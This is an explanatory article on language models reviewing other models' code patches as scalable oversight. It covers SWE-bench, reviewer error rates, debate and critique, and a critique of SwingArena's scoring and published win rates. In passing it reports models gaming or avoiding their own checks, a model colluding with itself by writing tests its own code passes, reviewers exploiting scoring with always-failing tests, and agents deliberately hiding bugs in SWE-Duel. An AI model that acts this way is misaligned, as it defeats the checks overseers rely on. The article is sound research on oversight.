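# Language models as reviewers of other models' code patches

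## Code review by language models and the problem of oversight

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change before it becomes part of a program. Language models can now write code faster than people can carefully read it (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, 2025), and developers increasingly have a second model review it. Whether this gives people real control over code they cannot check themselves depends on how well the second model tells good changes from bad ones and whether anyone can check the second model.

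### A small bug, from report to merge

Django, an open-source Python framework for building websites, has two username validators, short pieces of code that check whether a username is allowed. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Robert Grosse reported that both accepted a username ending in a newline, the invisible character that starts a new line of text. Both compared the username with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`. The square brackets list the permitted characters: letters, digits, the underscore and four punctuation marks. The `^` matches the start of the text and the `$` matches the end, but in Python `$` also matches just before a final newline. Grosse suggested `\A` and `\Z` instead, which match only at the very start and end.

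A report like this is called an issue, and a set of code changes that addresses it is called a patch. Contributors usually submit a patch as a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge changes from one branch of the code into another. The pull request's page shows the changed lines, the discussion and the results of automatic checks.

Django's *Submitting patches* asks contributors to include a regression test with a bug fix, and its reviewer checklist says the test should fail before the fix is applied. A test that passes with or without the fix is no evidence that the fix works. The tests for the username bug, in Django's *test_validators.py*, give each validator a list of names to accept, such as "joe" or "jean-marc", and a list to reject, which includes "trailingnewline" followed by a newline character.

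Continuous integration (CI) runs such tests automatically. In the set-up GitHub's *Continuous integration* describes, a server builds the project on each change, runs the tests along with style and security checks, and posts the results in the pull request. A person then reads the patch. In the username case, the reviewer objected that no test covered a newline at the start of a name. Running the existing tests could not have revealed that this one was missing. The contributor found that `^` and `\A` behave identically in these validators, went back to `^` and kept `\Z`. The project closed the ticket as fixed, and Django's source now has `^[\w.@+-]+\Z` in both places.

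### Models as author and reviewer

Suppose a model takes the contributor's place. This model, the submitter, receives Grosse's report and Django's code and returns a patch. A second model, the reviewer, reads the report and the patch, and may also search the rest of the code or run it. The reviewer then accepts the patch, rejects it, comments on it or writes a test against it. The judge gives the final verdict, and may be the reviewer, a person, another model or an automated test run.

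*From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a model's evaluation of software as a function. The inputs are the type of evaluation (scoring one item, comparing two or ranking several), the criteria, the item itself and, optionally, a reference such as a known correct solution. The output is a result, optionally with an explanation and suggestions for improvement. The reference matters here because a researcher testing a reviewer usually has a correct solution, while a reviewer in daily use normally has none, since the patch would be unnecessary if a fix already existed.

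Language model reviewers are attractive mostly because they save human time. He et al. cite a survey in which 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, chiefly because it is slow, costly and requires specialised knowledge. Open-source projects face the same pressure. Django's *Submitting contributions* warns that maintainers may close AI-generated patches without review if they show no evidence of manual verification.

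### SWE-bench and the golden patch

To measure a submitter or a reviewer, researchers need many patches and a way to tell which are correct. They usually get these from SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real fixes. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the fixes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

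In each task, a model receives the issue text, about 195 words on average, and the code from before the fix, about 438,000 lines on average, and must return a patch. The benchmark applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The first group contains tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it. The second contains tests that passed both before and after the fix, which check whether the patch breaks anything that already worked. The patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both groups.

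The golden patch is the human fix that the project accepted. It serves as the reference because the project's maintainers judged it good enough to merge, and because it shows that the hidden tests can be passed. It can also settle what a vague issue meant. Other patches can be correct too. The username bug is one of the tasks, and its golden patch uses `^` and `\Z`. Grosse's version uses `\A` and `\Z` and behaves the same way, so a judge that compared the text of the two patches would reject a correct one. This is the main reason for running tests instead.

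Tests also have gaps. Suppose a submitter fixes the username bug with the pattern `^[\w-]+\Z`. This solves the newline problem but also bans dots, plus signs and at signs from new usernames, which rules out every email address. None of the names in Django's two username tests contains those characters, so the patch would pass both. Another Django test might catch it, as might a reviewer who compared the old and new patterns. A plausible-but-wrong patch is one that passes a benchmark's own tests but fails stronger ones or does not do what the issue requires. These are the patches where a reviewer can add something to CI.

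Hidden tests can also reject correct patches, so a reviewer that disagrees with them is sometimes right. One SWE-bench task has tests that import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this example from an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently. The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, even though engineers had already screened the benchmark's 500 tasks for such faults. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

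Another problem is that a reviewer may have memorized the correct patch. In the earlier audit, OpenAI found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the golden patch for the username bug from the task's ID alone. Such a reviewer could compare a patch with the answer it remembers, which it could not do for new code.

### Two kinds of error, and strictness

A reviewer can accept a wrong patch (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). The table shows a hypothetical reviewer that judged 100 patches, 60 of which were correct.

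| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patch | 54 | 6 (false rejections) | 60 |
| Wrong patch | 10 (false acceptances) | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

In an example with 60 correct patches and 40 wrong ones, a reviewer rejects 6 of the correct patches and accepts 10 of the wrong ones. Its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong patches it accepts, is 25%. Its false rejection rate, the share of correct patches it rejects, is 10%. If a project merged all 100 patches, 40% of them would be wrong. If it merged only the 64 that the reviewer accepted (54 correct and 10 wrong), about 16% would be wrong.

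The false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate mean little separately. A reviewer that rejects every patch has a false acceptance rate of zero but is useless, because the project never receives a patch. A reviewer that rejects 75% of patches at random has a false acceptance rate of 25%, the same as the reviewer in the table. Only the false rejection rate distinguishes the two. The random reviewer rejects 75% of correct patches, while the reviewer in the table, which can read code, rejects 10%.

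A reviewer's error rates depend on its strictness and its discrimination. If a reviewer gives each patch a suspicion score and rejects every patch above a cut-off, the cut-off determines its strictness. A lower cut-off catches more wrong patches but also rejects more correct ones. Discrimination is how well the scores separate wrong patches from correct ones, and moving the cut-off does not improve it. An instruction such as "reject if in any doubt" may therefore reduce false acceptances without making the reviewer any better at finding faults. Checking whether discrimination has improved requires the rates of both false acceptances and false rejections, preferably at several levels of strictness.

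How strict a reviewer should be depends on the harm each kind of error does. Trębacz and colleagues let OpenAI's deployed reviewer miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, reasoning that developers bypass a noisy tool. For the automatic checks used in training code-writing models, they preferred to catch more bugs and accept more false alarms.

A reviewer's usefulness also depends on how often the submitter is wrong. If the submitter improves so that only 20 of 200 patches are wrong, and the reviewer in the table keeps the same two error rates, it rejects 15 of the 20 wrong patches and 18 of the 180 correct ones. More than half of its rejections are then mistakes, and a developer who sees mostly false alarms may reasonably stop reading the rejections.

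### Scalable oversight

The discussion so far has assumed that someone knows which patches are correct. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising models without such a person. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the ability to supervise models reliably even after they reach and pass human level. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, distinguish two versions of the problem: finding a training method that makes honesty a model's best strategy, and detecting when a model in use does something wrong. A code reviewer can serve either purpose, by supplying the training signal for the model that submits patches or by checking its patches before they are merged.

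Scalable oversight methods are hard to test because, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out, they are meant for tasks that people struggle to evaluate, so people also struggle to tell whether a method has worked. Bowman and colleagues take up a proposed workaround called sandwiching, in which researchers choose a task that the model does better than the people supervising it but worse than experts. The supervisors work without help from the experts, who only mark the result at the end. Bowman and colleagues also allow an existing set of correct answers to replace the experts. For code, the hidden tests and the golden patch can serve this purpose, though they have the flaws already described.

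A judge can agree with the correct answers most of the time without providing any oversight. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a judge that always believes the model, and is therefore usually right if the model is usually right. The equivalent in code review is a reviewer that accepts every patch. If 90% of the patches are correct, this reviewer is right 90% of the time but stops none of the incorrect patches.

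The main hope for doing better is that finding a fault is easier than writing correct code. Trębacz and colleagues argue that writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while refuting one usually takes a few well-chosen guesses and checks, and their measurements at OpenAI somewhat support this. For the username bug, anyone can prove the old pattern wrong by running it on a name with a newline at the end. But finding that example required knowing a quirk of Python that Grosse called little known. Accepting a patch is harder still, since the reviewer must be confident that no such example exists. Confirming a fault once someone has pointed to it does seem clearly easier than writing the code, and several proposals for scalable oversight build on this.

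A critique is a written account of an answer's faults, meant to help a judge. For a patch, it might identify the faulty line and include an input that makes the program fail. The judge then has to check a specific claim, which is less work than searching the whole patch.

In debate, two models (or two copies of one) argue for opposing answers before a judge who is usually weaker than they are. One might argue that a patch is correct and the other that it is not. Debate is meant to make false claims risky, because a capable opponent could expose them.

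Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question the model but hears no opponent. In many experiments, the researchers assign the answer at random. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, the opponent presumably helped.

### Which model is stronger

Researchers often call experiments on model reviewers "oversight", regardless of how capable the reviewer is compared with the model that wrote the patch. The reviewer's relative ability affects what a good result means.

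A stronger model can review a weaker model's patches much as a senior engineer reviews a junior colleague's work. This can be very useful, and may be enough for a project that wants fewer bugs. However, the most capable model has no stronger model to review it, and people who rely on the reviewer still have to decide whether to trust it.

The reviewer and the submitter may also be equally capable. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the same underlying model generates and reviews code as separate tasks. A second look can still catch slips, particularly if the reviewer runs the code. But a model that does not know how Python's `$` treats a final newline could write the username bug and then approve it. Trębacz and colleagues also watch for the model learning to game or avoid its own checks, which they say nobody can measure cleanly.

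A code review experiment directly tests oversight of a more capable system only if the reviewer is weaker than the submitter. People will be in that weaker position if models come to write code beyond human understanding. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe several ways to create this gap with current models: using a smaller model as judge, withholding information from the judge, or giving tools only to the supervised model. These methods may not be interchangeable. A judge that lacks a file may otherwise be as capable as the submitter, and a small model that can run tests may catch errors that a larger model makes without them.

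In many projects, a strong reviewer model advises a person, who then decides whether to merge the patch. The gap in ability between the person and the reviewer is then the one that matters, because the person has control only to the extent that they can tell a sound objection from a mistaken one and notice when the reviewer has missed something.

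## SwingArena: one model writes a patch and another writes tests to break it

A reviewer can object to a patch by writing a test that the patch fails. Anyone can then check what the program does by running the test, without relying on the reviewer's word. *SWINGARENA* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, uses this idea in a benchmark for comparing models. One model writes a patch for a real GitHub issue, a second model writes tests meant to break it, and the project's CI determines which model scores. The same arrangement could serve as oversight, but only if people can tell good tests from bad ones. The benchmark does this using the golden patch, which is the reference fix for the issue.

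### The tasks and the code the models see

Xu and colleagues collected pull requests linked to issues in popular GitHub projects, assuming that experts had usually reviewed the merged patches. They kept only the pull requests that passed all the project's CI checks. Grok-3-beta, a model from xAI, rated the clarity and difficulty of each problem and explained its ratings. Human annotators then confirmed or corrected the ratings and removed poor problems. The full dataset has about 2,300 issues with accepted solutions in C++, Python, Rust and Go. The contests use 400 of them, 100 per language.

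In every language, more than 93% of the issues scored 2 out of 3 for clarity, which the rating instructions describe as mostly clear but lacking minor details, such as what should happen in edge cases. A reviewer trying to break a patch looks for these edge cases. If the issue doesn't specify what should happen in one, a test for it can only check for a guess or for whatever the golden patch does.

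Whole projects are too long to give to a model, so SwingArena searches for relevant excerpts. It first ranks files by the words they share with the issue, using a formula called BM25, and keeps the top five. It then splits these files into pieces such as functions or blocks of code. CodeBERT, a small model trained on code and text, converts the issue and each piece into a list of numbers, and SwingArena ranks the pieces by how similar their lists are to the issue's. The competing model receives up to 16 pieces.

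This search often misses the relevant file. With the splitting method that Xu and colleagues adopted, the file changed by the golden patch was among the top ten results in only 34% of cases, compared with 21% for keyword matching alone. These figures are rough, since the reported rates fall slightly when the list grows from ten results to 20, which should be impossible on the same queries. Still, a submitter may lose a round because it was not given the right code.

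### A round, and who scores

The submitter receives the issue and the excerpts, and returns an explanation and a list of edits. CI runs on the patched code. The reviewer then receives the issue, the excerpts and the patch, and writes fewer than ten tests. Xu and colleagues describe the two models as working concurrently, but the reviewer's prompt includes the finished patch. The arena adds the tests to the patched code and runs CI again. Each model is the submitter for five of a contest's ten rounds and the reviewer for the other five.

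The submitter gains a point if its patch passes every test, including the reviewer's, and loses a point otherwise. The reviewer gains a point if its test fails on the submitter's patch, and loses a point if the test fails on the golden patch. The table applies these rules to patches that have already passed the project's own checks. The table also assumes that the arena discards any test that fails on the golden patch before scoring the submitter, which Xu and colleagues imply but do not state.

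| Submitted patch | Test on golden patch | Test on submitted patch | Submitter | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Passes | Passes | +1 | 0 |
| Correct | Passes | Fails | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | Fails | Passes or fails | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Passes | Passes | +1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Passes | Fails | −1 | +1 |
| Wrong | Fails | Passes or fails | +1 | −1 |

Points depend only on test results, so correct and wrong patches are scored the same way. A submitter with a wrong patch gains a point whenever the reviewer misses the fault or writes an invalid test. If the reviewer's test requires a detail that is in the golden patch but was not requested in the issue, a submitter with a correct patch loses a point. Xu and colleagues also say that a winning patch must agree with the golden patch, and they include a prompt that asks a model to compare the two, but they do not explain how this comparison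 affects the points.

The paper's pseudocode, Algorithm 1, gives a different rule from its prose. The reviewer loses a point if its test does not expose a "meaningful flaw", and the golden patch does not appear. A correct patch has no flaw to expose, so a reviewer that writes a fair test for it loses a point under Algorithm 1 but not under the prose version. The submitter's penalty also differs, since in Algorithm 1 the submitter loses a point only when its patch fails CI before the reviewer's tests are added.

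The difference would matter a lot if someone used the points to train a reviewer. Algorithm 1 would push the reviewer to be strict, because the reviewer could avoid a penalty only by finding something to fail. The difference probably matters less for how models behave in the benchmark, since the printed prompts ask for unit tests without mentioning points, but it does affect what the totals mean.

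### The gates on reviewer tests

A reviewer could easily win by writing a test that always fails. SwingArena therefore rejects any test that breaks one of several rules and withholds the reviewer's reward. Xu and colleagues do not say which exploit each rule is meant to prevent, but the likely reasons are fairly clear.

- **The test must compile and pass on the golden patch.** This blocks tests that fail on everything, along with most tests that expect the wrong result.
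- **The test must not change the program or existing tests.** Otherwise the reviewer could break the submitter's code and then report it as broken. *ADAPT* (2026), which describes a test-writing agent, imposes the same ban for the opposite reason: the agent might repair the code to make its own tests pass.
- **New test files have a line limit.** This presumably stops a reviewer from burying an unfair check in a huge file, or from trying so many checks that one is bound to fail.
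- **The test must not depend on chance or timing.** A test that fails at random half the time has a one in four chance of passing on the golden patch and then failing on the submitter's.
- **The test must follow the project's style rules.** Otherwise a badly formatted test could fail the joint run and cost the submitter a point.

The rule against chance is hard to enforce. Xu and colleagues inspected 100 failed trials and attributed 19 to fragile or unreliable tests. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes running every test twice on the unaltered code, a safeguard that takes little compute. That would cut the random test's chance of success from one in four to one in eight.

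SwingArena also doesn't require tests to fail on the original, buggy code, so a test unrelated to the issue can meet every requirement. *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark that includes test writing, is stricter. It requires tests to pass on the golden patch and fail on a set of plausible but wrong patches.

A test that fails on the buggy code and passes on the golden patch can still reject correct patches and accept wrong ones. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang et al., 2026) ran model-written tests against 82,579 patches for 619 tasks, and used the official tests to decide which patches were correct. In one task, the Caddy web server failed to start when its `default_bind` setting listed several addresses. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol wrote a test that failed on the buggy code and passed on the golden patch, but it rejected about half of the correct patches and accepted about a third of the wrong ones. Among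 other things, the test required an error when the setting was empty, which the issue had not requested.

Across all the tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's tests caught 89% of wrong patches but accepted only 50% of correct ones. SwingArena would have kept the Caddy test but discarded some of the others because they failed on the golden patch, so the figures overstate how often tests in the arena would reject correct patches.

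### The duplicate error message

Xu and colleagues include one worked example, from Ollama, a program that runs language models on the user's own computer. When a user asked for a model that did not exist, Ollama reported twice that it could not find the model. A correct patch would make the message appear only once.

The search for relevant code did poorly, and its top excerpt came from `stb_image.h`, a file for reading images. The submitter edited `server/sched.go` on a guess that several files shared the same error-handling code. The edit is at a point where Ollama reports that a model has failed to load and may be incompatible with the user's version. A model that does not exist never reaches the loading step, so the patch almost certainly leaves the duplicate message in place. The submitter also proposed editing a logging statement in another file, but the patch shown to the reviewer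 omits that change.

The reviewer accepted the submitter's diagnosis. It described its main test as checking that the error message appears only once for a model that does not exist. The test actually calls the loading function once and compares the resulting error with the incompatibility message, which is not the text that appeared twice. It never counts messages or runs the command from the issue. A second test checks that an existing model loads without an error, which is unrelated to the issue.

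Neither test would compile as printed. The main test creates a variable and never uses it, which is an error in Go, and the other uses two packages without importing them. The gates should have rejected both, but the CI log that follows ends in success. The log is abridged and does not list the tests' folder, so it may come from another run. If it is from this run, the submitter would earn a point for a patch that does not fix the bug.

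The main experiments used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so the results are weak evidence about the tests that current models would write. The reviewer's tendency to trust the submitted patch is a more general concern. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) warns that generated tests can rest on the same misreading of the issue as the patch. Hiding the patch from the reviewer may not help. When Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried this on a small set of patches in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, the tests got worse.

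### Reviewing without a golden patch

In SwingArena, a test that fails on the golden patch is a bad test. Everyday review has no golden patch, so a failing test may mean that either the patch or the test is wrong. Software researchers call this the test oracle problem. As *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explains, a test needs an input and a judgment about the correct output, and a model can get that judgment wrong.

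Suppose a reviewer of the Django username patch believes usernames should not contain plus signs, and writes a test that expects the validator to reject "joe+news". Every correct patch would fail this test, including SwingArena's golden patch, so the reviewer would lose a point there. In a real pull request, CI would report a failure that looked the same as one caused by a real bug. Someone would have to know Django's rules to see that the test was wrong.

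*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often this happens in practice. It describes a system that writes tests that pass on the code before a change and fail after it. Such a test shows that the change altered some behaviour, but not that the alteration was a mistake. Models and fixed rules filtered out likely false alarms, and people then chose which of the remaining cases to raise with engineers. Of the 41 cases raised, engineers confirmed eight as real bugs, four of them serious. Even after the filtering, about four in five were not confirmed as bugs. Typical bad tests required a certain number of function calls or a fixed order of items.

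Guo and colleagues studied patches for reported issues and kept a generated test only if it failed on the unpatched code. When the test still failed on the patched code, the patch was wrong 82% of the time. When the test passed, the patch was correct only 30% of the time. But 89 of the 121 patches were wrong, so rejecting every patch would have been right 74% of the time, and accepting every patch 26%. The comparison is rough because the tests settled only a minority of the cases, but it suggests that the tests did little better than these baselines.

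SwingArena's reliance on the golden patch limits what its design can offer as oversight. Without that patch, the scoring rule described in prose would reward the reviewer for any failing test and never penalise it for a wrong one, so the reviewer's best strategy would be to write a test that always fails. SwingArena resembles debate in that one model scores by exposing another's mistakes, but because it has the golden patch, it doesn't need a judge who can tell which side is right.

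The reviewer's tests could still help a person who makes that judgment. Like a critique, a test lets that person focus on one specific question, whether this input should give this result. Becker and colleagues asked engineers roughly this kind of question about their alarms, whether a particular change in behaviour was intended, and the engineers dismissed false alarms within minutes. But those engineers had just written or reviewed the code. A person who does not know what the program should do has to trust the reviewer. Passing tests help even less, since the patch may still have bugs that the tests did not cover.

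### Later contests between patch writers and test writers

Several contests from 2026 try to reduce the reliance on model-written expected results or human-written solutions. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) have an agent try to break programs written for programming competitions. The agent supplies only the input, and a verified standard solution supplies the expected output. This prevents the reviewer's most dangerous mistake, a wrong expected output, but it requires a program already known to be correct. According to *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), UTRL, a training method that pits a test writer against a code writer, also depends on reference programs.

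*ACE* (2026) uses no expected outputs. One model alternates between writing programs and writing inputs to break them, and it learns only from how the programs behave when run. Running programs can reveal a crash or a difference between two programs' outputs, but it cannot show which of two plausible answers is right. *Code-A1* (2026) trains separate models to write code and tests, with opposing goals. The separation matters because a single model in both roles could collude with itself, for instance by writing tests that its own code will pass.

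Minn, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Duel*, made a larger change to the contest. They object to SwingArena's reliance on human-written issues and golden patches. In their version, an agent called Red adds a new feature to a real project and writes tests for it. In a fresh session, Red hides a bug in the feature and writes secret tests that pass without the bug and fail with it. All the visible tests must still pass. To rule out impossible tasks, Red must repair the bug in a third session, given only what its opponent will see. The opponent, Blue, reviews the pull request without knowing that it contains a bug. Blue wins if its revised code passes the project's existing tests, the feature tests and the secret tests.

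Red's version without the bug serves as the golden patch. No person has approved it, so only Red's own feature tests and the project's existing tests check that it is correct. To see whether the secret tests were fair, Minn and colleagues checked 50 of the 158 turns that Blue lost only because it failed those tests. Blue had missed the bug in 45, the tests had rejected a valid repair in three, and two were unclear. That is much better than Becker and colleagues' record with real changes, but Red has a large advantage because it planted the bug and knows what to test for.

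Blue repaired the code in 85% of the 1,219 turns that had a valid task. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, was the best at repairs and succeeded 98% of the time. A different model, Claude Opus 4.8, was the best at hiding bugs, but only when it ran in a simple program called mini-swe-agent, where it beat its opponents in 27% of turns. In Anthropic's Claude Code, it beat them in 7%.

Minn and colleagues also kept DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the reviewer and varied the model that wrote the tasks. The reviewer failed on one of 25 tasks written by two older versions of GLM, and on six of 14 written by the newest. The samples are small, but the pattern is a concern for oversight because a reviewer that can handle today's submitters may miss more as submitters improve.

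Every pull request in SWE-Duel contains a bug, so the contest cannot measure how often a reviewer objects to correct code. A reviewer that treats every patch as buggy is penalized only if its changes break a test. The secret tests also exist only because Red planted the bug on purpose. A submitter that introduces a bug by accident has not identified it, so it cannot supply the test that would expose it.

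## What SwingArena's results show about correctness, assertiveness and strictness

Xu and colleagues draw conclusions from SwingArena about models' habits as well as their ability. They describe GPT-4o as an assertive patch writer, say that DeepSeek and Gemini prioritize correctness, and suggest that some models are stricter reviewers than others. The published numbers mostly do not support these conclusions, and the reported win rates cannot fit the paper's definition of them.

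### The four measures

Xu and colleagues define four measures. In the formulas, N is the number of tasks and Σ means adding up over all of them.

- **Submitter pass rate (SPR)** = (1/N) × Σ (project checks that the patch passes ÷ project checks run). A check is the smallest step of CI that has its own result. The reviewer's tests do not count.
- **Reviewer pass rate (RPR)** = (1/N) × Σ (reviewer's tests that pass on the golden patch ÷ reviewer's tests run).
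- **Win rate** = rounds in which the patch passes every check, including the reviewer's tests, and agrees with the golden patch ÷ all rounds.
- **Best@k** = (1/N) × the number of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

RPR measures whether tests are valid, and a test can be valid without catching any bugs. A reviewer whose tests only checked that 1 equals 1 would have an RPR of 100%. Xu and colleagues warn that a high win rate may reflect weak reviewer tests, and advise reading it alongside the two pass rates.

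The main experiment paired four models, all long superseded, in every combination, including each model against itself: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3.

| Submitter | Reviewer | RPR | SPR | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 71% | 68% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | Claude | 65% | 55% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | Gemini | 61% | 55% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek | 61% | 55% | 94% |
| Claude | GPT-4o | 66% | 55% | 89% |
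| Claude | Claude | 62% | 62% | 100% |
| Claude | Gemini | 59% | 55% | 96% |
| Claude | DeepSeek | 64% | 54% | 90% |
| Gemini | GPT-4o | 61% | 55% | 94% |
| Gemini | Claude | 60% | 56% | 96% |
| Gemini | Gemini | 72% | 63% | 91% |
| Gemini | DeepSeek | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | GPT-4o | 60% | 55% | 95% |
| DeepSeek | Claude | 60% | 55% | 95% |
| DeepSeek | Gemini | 68% | 64% | 96% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 70% | 66% | 96% |

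### Win rates above their ceiling

A patch that wins a round has passed all the project's checks, so it counts as 100% in the SPR average, while a losing patch counts as between 0% and 100%. The win rate therefore cannot exceed SPR on the same tasks, yet it is 28 to 41 points higher than SPR in all sixteen pairings.

The Best@3 results also conflict with the win rates. With three attempts per task, DeepSeek solved 59% of tasks, Gemini and GPT-4o each solved 57%, and Claude solved 55%. Three attempts should succeed at least about as often as one, yet the lowest win rate is 89%.

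Xu and colleagues may have counted wins only among patches that had already passed the project's checks. GPT-4o's 94% win rate against Gemini would then mean that Gemini's tests stopped 6% of those patches. The overall success rate would be about half, close to the Best@3 figures.

Alternatively, a task may have counted as won if the submitter succeeded in any of several rounds. The paper describes the final win rate as coming from "cumulative outcomes across rounds", with CI feedback between rounds. But for this to be the explanation, the feedback would have to help enormously, given how few tasks the models solved in three attempts.

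A formula best explains the win rates. In all sixteen rows, the win rate equals 100 minus the gap between RPR and SPR. For GPT-4o against itself, the gap is 71 − 68 = 3 and the win rate is 97%. Even if this relationship held for the unrounded rates, rounding the three rates separately would put about a quarter of the rows off by a point. The exact match in every row suggests that someone calculated the win rates from the rounded pass rates.

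If so, the win rate column does not measure how often submitters won. The formula gives a high number whenever the two pass rates are close, so a submitter and a reviewer that each scored 10% would get a win rate of 100%. Claude's 100% win rate against itself would mean only that its SPR and RPR were both 62%.

Xu and colleagues do not mention such a formula, and it fits only one of the eight pairings they report for smaller open models. The win rates in those pairings, 87% to 95%, also exceed the SPRs, which are 48% to 55%. Four rows in that table are labelled as self-play, but each lists a different model as the reviewer. In a separate experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B played both roles, and its success rate as submitter rose from 43% to 64% over 16 attempts. The chart labels this a win rate, but the same model has a win rate of 87% in the table of pairings, so the term seems to cover more than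 one quantity.

GPT-4o's SPR also varied unexpectedly, from 68% when it reviewed its own patches to 55% with every other reviewer. The choice of reviewer should not affect SPR, because SPR excludes the reviewer's tests and the submitter writes its patch first. Xu and colleagues also set the models' temperature to zero, which makes their output close to repeatable. If each pairing covered all 400 tasks, the 13-point difference is nearly four times the standard error, the typical size of chance variation.

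The SPRs fall into two groups: 62% to 68% for all four self-play pairings and the two between Gemini and DeepSeek, and 54% to 56% for the other ten. The SPR seems to depend more on the pairing than on which model wrote the patch. Different pairings may have used different tasks, or submitters may have learned from the reviewer's tests in earlier rounds. The companies could also have changed their models between runs. The published figures are not enough to determine which of these explains the difference.

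### Whether GPT-4o is the assertive submitter

GPT-4o does not stand out from the other models, even if the win rates are taken at face value. The table shows each model's average win rate over its four pairings in each role.

| Model | SPR as submitter | Win rate as submitter | RPR as reviewer | Submitters' win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.3% | 93.8% | 64.5% | 93.8% |
| Claude | 56.5% | 93.8% | 61.8% | 95.3% |
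| Gemini | 59.5% | 95.3% | 65.0% | 94.3% |
| DeepSeek | 60.0% | 95.5% | 64.8% | 95.0% |

Xu and colleagues credit GPT-4o with an "aggressive patching advantage" because it won at least 90% of rounds against every reviewer. Gemini won at least 91% against every reviewer, and DeepSeek at least 95%. They describe those two models' win rates as slightly lower than GPT-4o's, but on average they are slightly higher.

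GPT-4o reached a CI pass rate of 68%, although Xu and colleagues also credit DeepSeek and Gemini with the highest rates, up to 66% and 64%. DeepSeek and Gemini do have the highest average SPRs, but by less than two points over GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues cite GPT-4o's pairing with Claude, where RPR was 65% and SPR 55%, as evidence that GPT-4o's correctness varies. The RPR in that pairing describes Claude's tests, so it is little evidence of the quality of GPT-4o's patches.

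The larger problem is that winning does not measure assertiveness, because a submitter can win by cautiously changing one character. Xu and colleagues do not compare how large the models' patches were, how many files they changed, or how willing the models were to submit patches they doubted.

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Xu and colleagues' inspection of failed trials. Incomplete fixes across several files made up 38% of GPT-4o's failures, compared with 31% for all models, and they attribute this to aggressive patching. But missing some of the files that needed changes could just as well be a sign of caution, since the patch did too little. If the 100 failures were split about evenly among the four models, the difference is also only about two failures.

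In the first version of the SwingArena abstract, Xu and colleagues wrote that models like GPT-4o "excel at aggressive patch generation", while DeepSeek and Gemini prioritize correctness. The final abstract mentions only differing tendencies across models. The numbers for the sixteen pairings did not change between versions, and the final paper's main text still describes GPT-4o as excelling in assertive patch generation. ML Anthology still lists the paper with the earlier abstract, so readers may well see the stronger claim without the revised wording.

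### Whether some reviewers are stricter

A stricter reviewer should make it harder for submitters to win. Submitters' average win rates varied by only 1.5 percentage points across the four reviewers, from 93.8% of rounds against GPT-4o to 95.3% against Claude, with Gemini and DeepSeek in between.

A win rate of 94% over 400 rounds has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Averaging four pairings reduces it to 0.6 points if all 1,600 rounds are independent, and the difference between two such averages then has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The rounds reuse the same tasks, so the true error is hard to estimate, but chance could easily produce a gap of 1.5 points between the highest and lowest of four reviewers. Reliably detecting a real difference of that size would take about 4,000 independent rounds per reviewer.

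Xu and colleagues cite two win rates as evidence that strictness differs: GPT-4o won 90% of rounds against Claude, and Claude won 89% against GPT-4o. The difference is one point, with a standard error of about two points. Both the submitter and the reviewer change between the two figures, so even far more data would not isolate the reviewer's effect. GPT-4o was the strictest of the four reviewers on average, though the averages may not be meaningful. Xu and colleagues instead describe it as more permissive about style and formatting, based on what they call a qualitative observation.

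The paper's appendix takes another approach. For each submitter, Xu and colleagues compare SPR under another reviewer with SPR in self-play. They report median changes between −2 and +1 points when Gemini or DeepSeek reviews, and a wider spread for GPT-4o. The sixteen pairings give a different picture:

| Reviewer | Changes in the other submitters' SPR | Median |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −7, −8, −11 | −8 |
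| Claude | −13, −7, −11 | −11 |
| Gemini | −13, −7, −2 | −7 |
| DeepSeek | −13, −8, +1 | −8 |

GPT-4o's changes vary the least, and the −2 and +1 in the appendix match only the two pairings between Gemini and DeepSeek. Xu and colleagues may have taken medians over individual task results, which they do not publish. In any case, SPR leaves out the reviewer's tests, so it cannot measure how strict those tests are.

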